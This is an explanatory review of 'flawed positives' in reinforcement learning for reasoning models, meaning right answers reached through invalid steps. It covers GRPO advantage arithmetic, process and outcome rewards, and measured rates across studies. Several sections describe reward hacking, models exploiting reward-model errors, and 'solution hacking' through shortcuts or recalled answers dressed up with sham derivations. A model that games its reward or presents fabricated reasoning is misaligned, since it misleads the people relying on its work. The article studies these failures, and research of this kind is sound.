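# Right answers from wrong reasoning: outcome rewards, generative reward models and step-ratio rewards in training language models to reason

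## What is a flawed positive, and how does outcome-reward training work?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers train language models to solve problems in mathematics, code and science. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and training makes the attempts with the right answer more likely. Because the program checks only the answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps, called a flawed positive, gets the same reward as a sound one. Researchers disagree about how far this training entrenches bad reasoning, and about whether a second model that reads and grades the reasoning can prevent it. Most of the published experiments use open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so they provide limited evidence about larger models or other subjects.

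*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Soochow University and ByteDance, proposes a training method called Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization. It includes a clear example of a flawed positive, on a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to A. His list has 2024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

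For each a in A, a set with largest element a contains a and any selection of the a − 1 smaller positive integers, so there are 2^(a−1) such sets. So 2024 must be a sum of distinct powers of two, and the only such sum is 1024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. These powers correspond to a = 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, so A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and its elements sum to 55.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, also answered 55. It subtracted one from each count to exclude the empty set, although a set with a largest element cannot be empty. It then assumed, without argument, that A = {1, ..., n} and tried values of n. It got a total of 1023 for n = 10 and 2047 for n = 11, neither of which fits. The model wrote that 1023 + 10 = 1033 was "too large", kept n = 10 anyway, and added the numbers from 1 to 10, which happen to sum to 55. With A = {1, ..., 10}, Bob's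 list would have 1023 sets, about half the number in the question.

### Where the definition draws the line

A rollout is one complete attempt, reasoning and answer, sampled from the model during training. Suppose a rollout consists of steps x₁, ..., xₙ and ends in the answer â, and the reference answer is a*. Ding and colleagues call the rollout a flawed positive if â = a* and at least one step xₜ is logically invalid.

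A program can check the first condition, but the second requires a judgement about every step, and researchers use different standards for it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also count a jump in reasoning, where the solution states a result without the steps that would justify it, even if every written sentence is true. But they let annotators ignore minor slips that do not affect the answer. Any reported rate of flawed positives therefore depends in part on the annotators' instructions.

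A verifier false positive, unlike a flawed positive, is a wrong answer or program that the automatic checker accepts. Training on code is prone to this error because the checker is a set of tests, which may be weak. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues found in controlled arithmetic experiments that such systematic errors can make a model's performance level off at a low point or collapse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin worked out mathematically when the reward rises while correctness falls.

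Better tests would reduce that fault, but they wouldn't help with the AIME solution, where the checker was right to accept 55. The term "false positive" can be confusing because Wang and colleagues use it for a right answer with wrong reasoning, while the papers on code use it for wrong programs.

Solutions that correct their own errors are harder to classify. Suppose a model writes a false equation, notices the error, says so, and derives the answer from the corrected equation. Read literally, the definition still counts this rollout as a flawed positive, since one of its steps is invalid. Ding and colleagues also instruct their grading model to return the earliest paragraph that contains an error, with no exception for errors the solution later withdraws. But one could argue that a solution should be judged only by the steps its answer finally relies on, which don't include the withdrawn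 equation.

Ding and colleagues regard self-correction as useful early in training, but suggest that a right answer that depends heavily on long stretches of it could count as a flawed positive. They report that their method shifts away from such rollouts over time. Their objection is partly about efficiency, since they think a model that can solve a problem directly should do so. That seems separate from invalidity, because a long, wandering derivation can use more computing time and still be sound.

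A model can also announce a correction without making one. In another of their examples, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had to find a number k and derived the equation k³ − 6k² + 24k − 35 = 0. The coefficient of k should have been 12. The model tried k = 5, got 60 instead of 0, declared an error, tried 5 again with the same result, and gave 5 as its final answer. Five is correct because it solves the equation the model should have derived. This rollout is a flawed positive on any of the readings above.

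### From a right answer to a training signal

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. RLVR replaces this model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Ding and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while other researchers give 0 for a wrong answer, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the rollout's final answer.

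Ding and colleagues, like many others, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn rewards into updates to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs less memory. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's rollouts with one another. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same question, eight in the FAPO experiments. To calculate each rollout's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

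In a group of eight rollouts with three right answers and five wrong ones, the rewards add up to 3 − 5 = −2, so the mean is −0.25. Each reward squared is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.97. A rollout with a right answer gets (1 + 0.25) / 0.97 = +1.29, and one with a wrong answer gets (−1 + 0.25) / 0.97 = −0.77. If one of the three rollouts with right answers is the AIME solution above, it gets +1.29 too.

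In general, let c, f and w be the shares of the group that are fully correct, flawed positive and wrong. The mean reward is c + f − w, the standard deviation is 2√(w(c + f)), and the advantage of every right rollout is √(w / (c + f)). Because c and f enter only as a sum, a group with three sound solutions and a group with three flawed positives produce updates of the same size and direction for their right answers. Scoring wrong answers 0 instead of −1 gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

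How strongly GRPO reinforces a right answer depends on how often the model gets that question right. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, it has an advantage of √7, or 2.65. If seven succeed, each has an advantage of 0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, identifies the division by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A flawed positive, such as a lucky guess, therefore gets one of the largest possible advantages when the model's other attempts at the question fail. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

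*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO with an outcome reward assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout. The algorithm then divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it. It limits how much a change in this ratio can count, to keep a single update from going too far; Ding and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. In the AIME solution, the mistaken sentence about the empty set receives the same advantage as the correct sentence about subsets just before it. Similarly, a rollout that reasons well for nine steps and slips in the tenth gets a negative advantage on all ten.

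### Feedback on the steps

A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps, either alone or together with the final answer. It can locate a mistake, but no simple program can compute it for reasoning in ordinary language, so a person or a second model has to judge the steps.

A discriminative process reward model (PRM) reads a solution and outputs a score for each step without writing any critique. Developers can combine the step scores into a score for the whole solution, for instance by multiplying them.

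A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that writes a critique before it gives its verdict or score. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), writing the critique first helps because it identifies the error explicitly, whereas a score alone only signals that something is wrong.

Researchers compared outcome and process feedback before RLVR. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did so with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To measure flawed positives, annotators read solutions with correct answers and recorded the "trace error", the share with at least one wrong step. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5 percent of the answers wrong, close to the 22.3 percent for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their trace errors differed more, at 19.8 and 11.4 percent respectively. In one solution, the outcome-trained model correctly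 calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, then doubled the number because "there are 2 days in a day".

These trace figures are rough. Depending on whether one or both annotators must mark an error for it to count, the figure ranges from 7.9 to 31.7 percent for the outcome-trained model and from 4.8 to 18.0 percent for the model that imitated human solutions. The two models also had different starting points. When the team added outcome training to the imitation model, trace error went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which is not a statistically significant change. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that outcome training did not teach sound steps as imitation did, but much weaker evidence that it made sound reasoning worse. The method also generated 96 attempts per problem and trained the model on those with the right answer, but unlike GRPO, it did not penalize the wrong ones.

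When Uesato and colleagues used a second model, a learned reward model, as the grader in training instead of the answer key, trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. In both cases, the reward model also chose among the finished solutions. Although it had learned only from final answers, its judgements agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, and with the answer-based labels from its training only 77 percent of the time. The team suspects that the model could recognise a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer, but cautions that this may be specific to the domain.

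In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step. They used the reward models only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the solver with reinforcement learning. The process-supervised model picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, and it beat the outcome-supervised model at every number of candidate solutions tested. This score is based only on final answers, so a flawed positive counts as a success.

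In a smaller, more relevant experiment in the same paper, Lightman and colleagues trained one set of outcome-supervised reward models on answer checking and another on whole-solution verdicts from their large PRM. The second set did noticeably better, and they attribute the gap to right answers with wrong reasoning, which answer checking labels as correct. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the near-tie in final answers that Uesato and colleagues had found, because in their own data a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

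RLVR still uses outcome rewards. The usual reason, given by Ding and colleagues, is that a rule-based reward limits reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. PRMs are more vulnerable to this because they learn from imperfect labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a PRM's scores can exploit the PRM's errors. Another reason is that outcome rewards need less supervision. Uesato and colleagues put it at one to four tokens per question for a final answer, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

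## How common are flawed positives, and what kinds are there?

Researchers usually report flawed positives as a share of right answers, f / (c + f). Ding and colleagues measured this share on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Three open models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B) attempted the problems, and a fourth, Qwen3-32B, judged their reasoning. It marked 20 to 40 percent of the rollouts with right answers as flawed. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary outcome reward, the model got more answers right, but the flawed share stayed at about 30 percent.

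Flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, which are also the problems where GRPO reinforces a right answer most strongly.

Tests of finished models had already shown flawed positives. Ding and colleagues say their share reaches up to 50 percent in some cases, citing ProcessBench, a December 2024 benchmark that tests whether a model can locate the error in a solution, and a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on process reward models.

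In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also takes images as input, on visual questions and illustrated mathematics problems. Of about 230,000 responses, 20,600 had the right answer but reasoning that two larger models both rejected. That is 8.9 percent of all responses and roughly 15 percent of those with right answers. People checked 1,000 of the rejected responses and confirmed a flaw in 95.8 percent. The count probably leaves out some flawed responses, because it includes only those that both models rejected. In one case, the model had to count the horses in a photograph. It missed one horse and invented another behind a fence, so its answer of four was still correct.

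*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its main counts on human grading. Four PhD students graded solutions to 170 competition and textbook-style problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the team had trained with an outcome reward, wrote the solutions. The students found a flaw in 152 of the 403 solutions that reached the right answer, or 38 percent.

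When pooled across that model and a second one, which the team had trained with a rubric-based reward, the flawed share varied a lot between problem sets. It was 14 percent on MATH-500, 41 percent on the 2024 AIME, 45 percent on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and 53 percent on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems. MATH-500 consists of the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues used, and Mang and colleagues sampled 50 of them.

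### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained model into six kinds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a first list of kinds, and the students revised it and classified the solutions.

| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution turns out to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
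| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After several confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest area does occur in that case |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

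Some of these flaws are more serious than others. About a quarter of the solutions are classed as neglecting preconditions, a category that includes omissions one extra line would fix. A model that habitually skips the check for zero will still get most answers right, but cancelling digits will usually produce a wrong answer on the next fraction.

Some coincidences are harder to spot than the one with 16/64. In one problem, a process reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again. The task is to find the point's starting position from its position after six applications of the process. The model counted each of the three operations as a whole application, so it reversed the process twice instead of six times. It still got the right answer, because two applications of this process return any point to its starting position.

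A single solution can have several kinds of flaw. On an olympiad problem that asks for all pairs of functions satisfying an equation, the model tried two guesses that failed, then gave the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and declared it a solution. Later it computed f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which did not affect the answer. The counts in the table therefore depend partly on which flaw an annotator thought most important.

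### Do miracle steps come from memory?

Mang and colleagues suspected that a model can make a miracle step because it already has access to the answer. To test this, they made the model output a final answer without any reasoning, and used beam search, which follows the most probable continuations in parallel, to list its top 64 candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83 percent of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63 percent for the other kinds of flaw.

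The team concludes that memorization is probably a significant contributor. They think the model saw some questions with their answers during its initial training and recalls the answer but not the derivation. They find other explanations insufficient. The problems are hard, since the model solves fewer than 20 percent of the competition problems in a single attempt. Blind guessing would also do much worse, because an AIME answer can be any integer from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only 6.4 percent of the time. But they call the link to memorization correlational and acknowledge that easy problems, guessable answers and rough estimation may also contribute.

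That caution is justified. A miracle step enters the sample only if the model reached the right answer without writing out a derivation. Such answers would probably rank high on the list whether the model remembered them, estimated them or worked them out without writing the steps down. The 20-point gap could also plausibly be chance if the comparison rests on the 131 classified solutions, because the two groups would then contain only 21 and 110 cases.

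Some of the candidate lists look more like estimation than recall. For an AIME question whose answer is 809, the list also contains 807, 808 and 810. For another question, whose answer is 468, Mang and colleagues print 13 of the candidates, 12 of which are multiples of 13. It is not obvious why a model that had memorized the answer would produce such a list, but a model combining quantities from the question might.

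A more direct test would be to repeat the probe on problems written after the model's training data was collected. If the correct answers still appeared on the lists as often, memorization could not be the main explanation. The existing experiment is good evidence that the model can often reach an answer without a written derivation, but it provides little evidence about how the model does so.

### Stronger models and harder questions

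Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 and had people judge one response per question. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

These rates apply only to the 32 questions tested. The team chose them because its own small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and had used flawed reasoning every time it was right. That selects for questions on which a shortcut happens to work. The sample is also small, so a 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 6 to 31 percent. The annotators noted that o4-mini often wrote very little, which made its reasoning harder to assess and may have raised its rate.

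Many of the errors were gaps in rigour. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, all the models overlooked that the points could lie in different orders. GPT-5 failed another question because it ignored the case where a denominator is zero. The experiment shows that large models still leave such gaps, but not how often they do so on ordinary problems.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement for later models. It covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The study looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning the problem is meant to test, such as searching numerically, recalling a formula without deriving it, or guessing an answer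 and checking it against one condition. A panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the solutions by majority vote, and no model judged its own work.

| Model | Answers right (%) | Share of right answers judged to be hacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 |
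| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 |

The two weakest models have the highest rates, but accuracy explains little of the variation among the rest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview get similar numbers of answers right, but GPT-5.5's rate is more than twice as high. In a separate comparison within model families, hacking became less common with each version of GPT and Gemini tested. In Claude Opus, it declined up to version 4.7, then rose from 20.4 to 35.2 percent of solutions in version 4.8.

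A solution can be a hack without being a flawed positive. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until six of them multiplied to the given number. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched for the primes instead of using the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer, and every step of the solution could be valid.

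The team also ran a step-by-step error checker on solutions with right answers. It found no errors in 14.7 percent of the hacks, but flagged errors in 53 percent of the solutions counted as clean. The hack rates therefore don't measure how common flawed positives are, although hacks and flawed positives overlap heavily.

Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, the panel missed 39 percent of the hacks the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Those error rates alone don't establish a lower bound, because false alarms would outnumber misses, and the panel would overcount hacks, if the true share of hacks was below about 30 percent.

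The sampling probably inflates the false-alarm rate, though, because the team deliberately included extra solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged. When they corrected that judge's results for the sampling, the estimates for the three strongest models at the time rose. In mathematics, they rose from 31 to about 37 percent of all solutions. Undercounting is therefore plausible, but not certain for every model in the table.

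Ren and colleagues then tested whether the models could have derived the answers properly by telling three of them to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, hacks fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent of solutions, and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share of problems with a right answer and no hack fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, so most of the lost score had come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation. On the contest mathematics problems, which were easier, some versions of the instruction increased the number of properly derived answers.

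### Why the rates differ so much

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no flawed positives in mathematics. This is a different team from the one that wrote *Examining False Positives*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and they describe disagreement between answer and reasoning as "extremely low" for all the models they tested. They argue that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning will rarely produce the right one.

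They found the opposite when models had to choose the better of two responses to a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of the cases where it chose correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such comparisons in 44 percent. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

"Flawed" has a looser meaning here. The team measured how well a model's main criticisms matched those people wrote about the same responses, so a critique could fail because it was false or because it was true but focused on something minor. This method agreed with the team's own labels on 92 percent of 49 hand-labelled examples.

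A model's right answers are more likely to be lucky guesses when questions have fewer options. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of the questions and guesses at random on the others. With two options, it gets half of its guesses right, so a third of its right answers are lucky. With 1,000 possible answers, the lucky share is about 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues note that, for this reason, developers often remove multiple-choice questions from training data or rewrite them, but a comparison between two responses can't be rewritten that way.

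The calculation does not explain the 41 percent that Mang and colleagues found on the AIME, where there are 1,000 possible answers. The probe with 64 candidates showed that the model does not guess blindly there. It can narrow the range first, and in mathematics it can often check a guess against the question. The form of the answer may affect how easy this is. Ren and colleagues found hacks in 42 percent of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 16 percent on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark that asks for formulas. They suggest that this may be because integers are easier to search for than formulas.

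Problem difficulty explains more of the disagreement. In Ren and colleagues' study, hacks made up 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent of solutions to contest problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam questions. These figures include attempts that ended in a wrong answer. On the easy mathematics problems, which came from the two lowest levels of MATH, the rate was 0.5 percent. A shortcut adds little when a model can solve the problem directly. MATH-500 was also the easiest of the four sets in Mang and colleagues' study, so a low rate on it is weak evidence of a low rate on competition problems.

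But difficulty can't explain why two teams got such different results on MATH-500 with the same judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 94 (30 percent) of the 316 right answers in Mang and colleagues' sample, while their annotators flagged 44. The two studies used different solvers and gave the judge different instructions. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini a list of six error types and asked it to report even "imprecise points", whereas Wang and colleagues had it compare each solution with a reference. Neither study varied the solver and the instructions separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

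Other comparisons confirm that the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. When Ren and colleagues gave the same 300 solutions to three models, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 26.4 percent and GPT-5.2 46.4 percent. Judges' instructions also differ, as Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore errors that a solution later corrects, while Ding and colleagues made no such exception.

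The share of flawed positives a judge catches also depends on the reference it is given. Lu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter judge on 30,000 responses with right answers and flawed reasoning. It caught 50 percent of them when given only the correct answer, and 82 percent when given a full solution. The test somewhat favours the full solution, because the team had used judges with full solutions to assemble the responses.

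Mang and colleagues describe Gemini as reliable, citing a precision of 98 percent on the solutions it accepted as sound. Gemini was less accurate on the solutions it flagged. The annotators considered 93 of the 388 flagged solutions across all four problem sets (24 percent) sound, including 50 of the 94 on MATH-500. If Gemini penalized rollouts during training on problems like those in MATH-500, more than half of its penalties would fall on reasoning that the annotators would accept.

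## Does an outcome reward strengthen flawed reasoning or remove it?

A judge that rejects sound reasoning can do harm, so the case for using one depends partly on how well outcome rewards work alone. Flawed reasoning gets the full reward whenever it reaches the right answer, so training might strengthen it. But it presumably reaches the right answer less often than sound reasoning, so training might remove it instead.

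### The case for removal

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the second possibility into a theorem about GRPO. They call a rollout's reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. The theorem depends on the probability that a given way of reasoning ends in the right answer, or its hit rate. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α their hit rate, and β the hit rate of all other rollouts. On average, c = pα and f = (1 − p)β.

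The theorem holds if correct reasoning has a higher hit rate than flawed reasoning (α > β) and the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, rollouts with correct reasoning get a positive advantage on average, and those with flawed reasoning get a negative one.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is α for correct reasoning and β for the rest. The average over the whole group is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting μ leaves α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β) for correct reasoning and β − μ = −p(α − β) for the rest. GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), which is positive and so doesn't change their signs. Since α is larger than β, the result is positive for correct reasoning and negative for the rest.

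Wen and colleagues conclude that updates make correct reasoning steadily more likely. They also expect this to speed up, because training should raise α and lower β, but the proof doesn't cover that part.

The assumption about hit rates is easy to satisfy. A valid and complete derivation ends in the right answer unless the model miscopies it or the reference is wrong, so α should be close to 1. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may acquire a bias in its initial training that happens to produce right answers, and that outcome rewards could then reinforce it. They suggest correcting this with human feedback or guidance from outside the model's own attempts.

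### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues also wanted to resolve a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with the base models they were trained from. They measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a question has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR only made that reasoning easier to sample.

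Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' later successes were right answers with flawed reasoning. They therefore defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. If a model makes 1,024 attempts at a question and gets 8 right answers, 2 of them with sound reasoning, its Pass@128 is about 66 percent but its CoT-Pass@128 is about 23 percent.

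The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained on mathematics problems with an outcome reward. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each solution three times. Wen and colleagues calculated separate results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

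On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@K than the base model for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gain was less apparent on MATH-500 and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, because the base model could already solve those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with integer answers.

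One AIME problem concerns rhombuses centred on the origin with corners A, B, C and D on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. It asks for the greatest number less than BD² for every such rhombus. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. It then called the diagonal a and placed the intersection of the diagonals at (a/2, a/2), although the problem puts it at the origin. It treated this point as lying on the hyperbola and got a² = 480, which is the correct answer. For a square with its corners on the hyperbola, BD² is 960, so the second mistake happened to halve that value and produce the correct answer.

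The AIME results are fairly good evidence that outcome training made sound solutions easier to find, although they come from a single pair of models. Requiring three favourable verdicts reduces the judge's false-acceptance rate to its cube, as Wen and colleagues calculate, only if the three errors are independent. A judge that misses a subtle mistake once will probably miss it again, so the repeated judging adds less certainty than it seems to. The judge also treated missing steps as errors, so part of the gain may come from the trained model writing out more of its work.

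CoT-Pass@K also ignores flawed positives entirely. It can rise while they become more common too, so it can't tell us whether training removes them.

### What the average hides

The theorem compares correct reasoning with all incorrect reasoning taken together. The same proof works for any way of dividing the rollouts. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why solutions get longer during training, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short".

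In a large group, a way of reasoning with hit rate h has an average advantage of (h − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's mean success rate and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. GRPO therefore strengthens a way of reasoning exactly when its hit rate exceeds μ. This average has the same sign in small groups, because the advantages within a group always add up to zero. Whether the reasoning is valid matters only through its effect on the hit rate.

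Suppose a model answers the same question many times. In some rollouts it reasons soundly, in others it recalls the answer and makes up a derivation to fit it, and in the rest it gets the answer wrong. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Way of reasoning | Share of rollouts | Hit rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 0.95 | +0.92 |
| Recall with a sham derivation | 20% | 0.90 | +0.82 |
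| Blunders | 50% | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| All incorrect reasoning together | 70% | 0.29 | −0.39 |

The mean success rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.49. Incorrect reasoning as a whole has a success rate of 0.29 and a negative advantage, as the theorem requires. That average is negative only because blunders are so common. Recall, which is also incorrect reasoning, has an advantage of +0.82, nearly as high as that of sound reasoning.

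Recall eventually loses its advantage. If each way of reasoning grows or shrinks in proportion to its average advantage, sound reasoning has grown to 65 percent of rollouts and recall to 34 percent by the time blunders have dropped to about 1 percent. The mean success rate is then 0.92, slightly above recall's, so recall starts to decline.

That decline is slow because the hit rate of sound reasoning is only 0.05 higher than that of recall, whereas it is 0.90 higher than that of blunders. Reducing recall relative to sound reasoning by a given factor therefore takes 18 times as long as reducing blunders by the same factor. About half of all groups of eight also contain only right answers at this point, and those groups contribute nothing to training.

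Wen and colleagues expected β, the share of incorrect reasoning that reaches a right answer, to fall during training, but in this example it rises from 0.29 to 0.87. It rises because training removes the incorrect reasoning that leads to wrong answers and leaves the rest. Flawed positives, the right answers reached through incorrect reasoning, fall from 42 to 33 percent of right answers but rise from about 20 to 30 percent of all rollouts. Whether training strengthened flawed reasoning therefore depends on which of these two percentages one uses.

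The result can be worse on hard questions. If the model never produces a sound solution to a question, then p = 0, the theorem's comparison doesn't apply, and every positive advantage on that question goes to a flawed positive.

Even when some solutions are sound, training may make the model less likely to attempt a derivation. Suppose 80 percent of rollouts attempt one and succeed 30 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent recall the answer and succeed 60 percent of the time. The mean success rate is 0.36. Successful derivations get an advantage of +1.33, which again agrees with the theorem. But the average advantage is −0.13 across all derivations and +0.50 across all recalled answers. Because success can't be predicted at the start of a derivation, training on balance makes the model less likely to start one.

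### Counting flawed positives during training

Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives are most common on rarely solved questions, which partly fits this picture. They treat a model's success rate on a question as a proxy for its progress in learning that question. They describe flawed positives as "stepping stones", meaning that a model first reaches the answer by a shortcut and then learns to derive it.

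The flawed share of right answers stayed near 30 percent throughout the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it should have fallen as the model improved if questions went through those stages. The finding about rarely solved questions came from comparing different questions at one moment, and the questions a model often solves may be ones where shortcuts were never useful. Alternatively, the model may have kept finding new shortcuts on harder questions while it learned to derive the answers to easier ones.

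Outcome training can also produce more right answers with flawed reasoning even if their share of all right answers stays constant. If a model's success rate rises from 20 to 60 percent and 30 percent of its right answers still rest on flawed reasoning, the number of these flawed answers per 1,000 rollouts rises from 60 to 180. Sound solutions also triple, so flawed reasoning has become more common relative to wrong answers but has only persisted at the same rate relative to sound solutions.

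If GRPO acted on each complete solution separately, sound solutions and flawed positives would grow at the same rate, and the share of flawed positives among correct answers would stay flat. The share can change only because the model learns general habits, some of which succeed more often than others. Ding and colleagues do think that rewarding both kinds of solution equally holds models back, and in a preliminary trial accuracy rose further when they penalized flawed positives.

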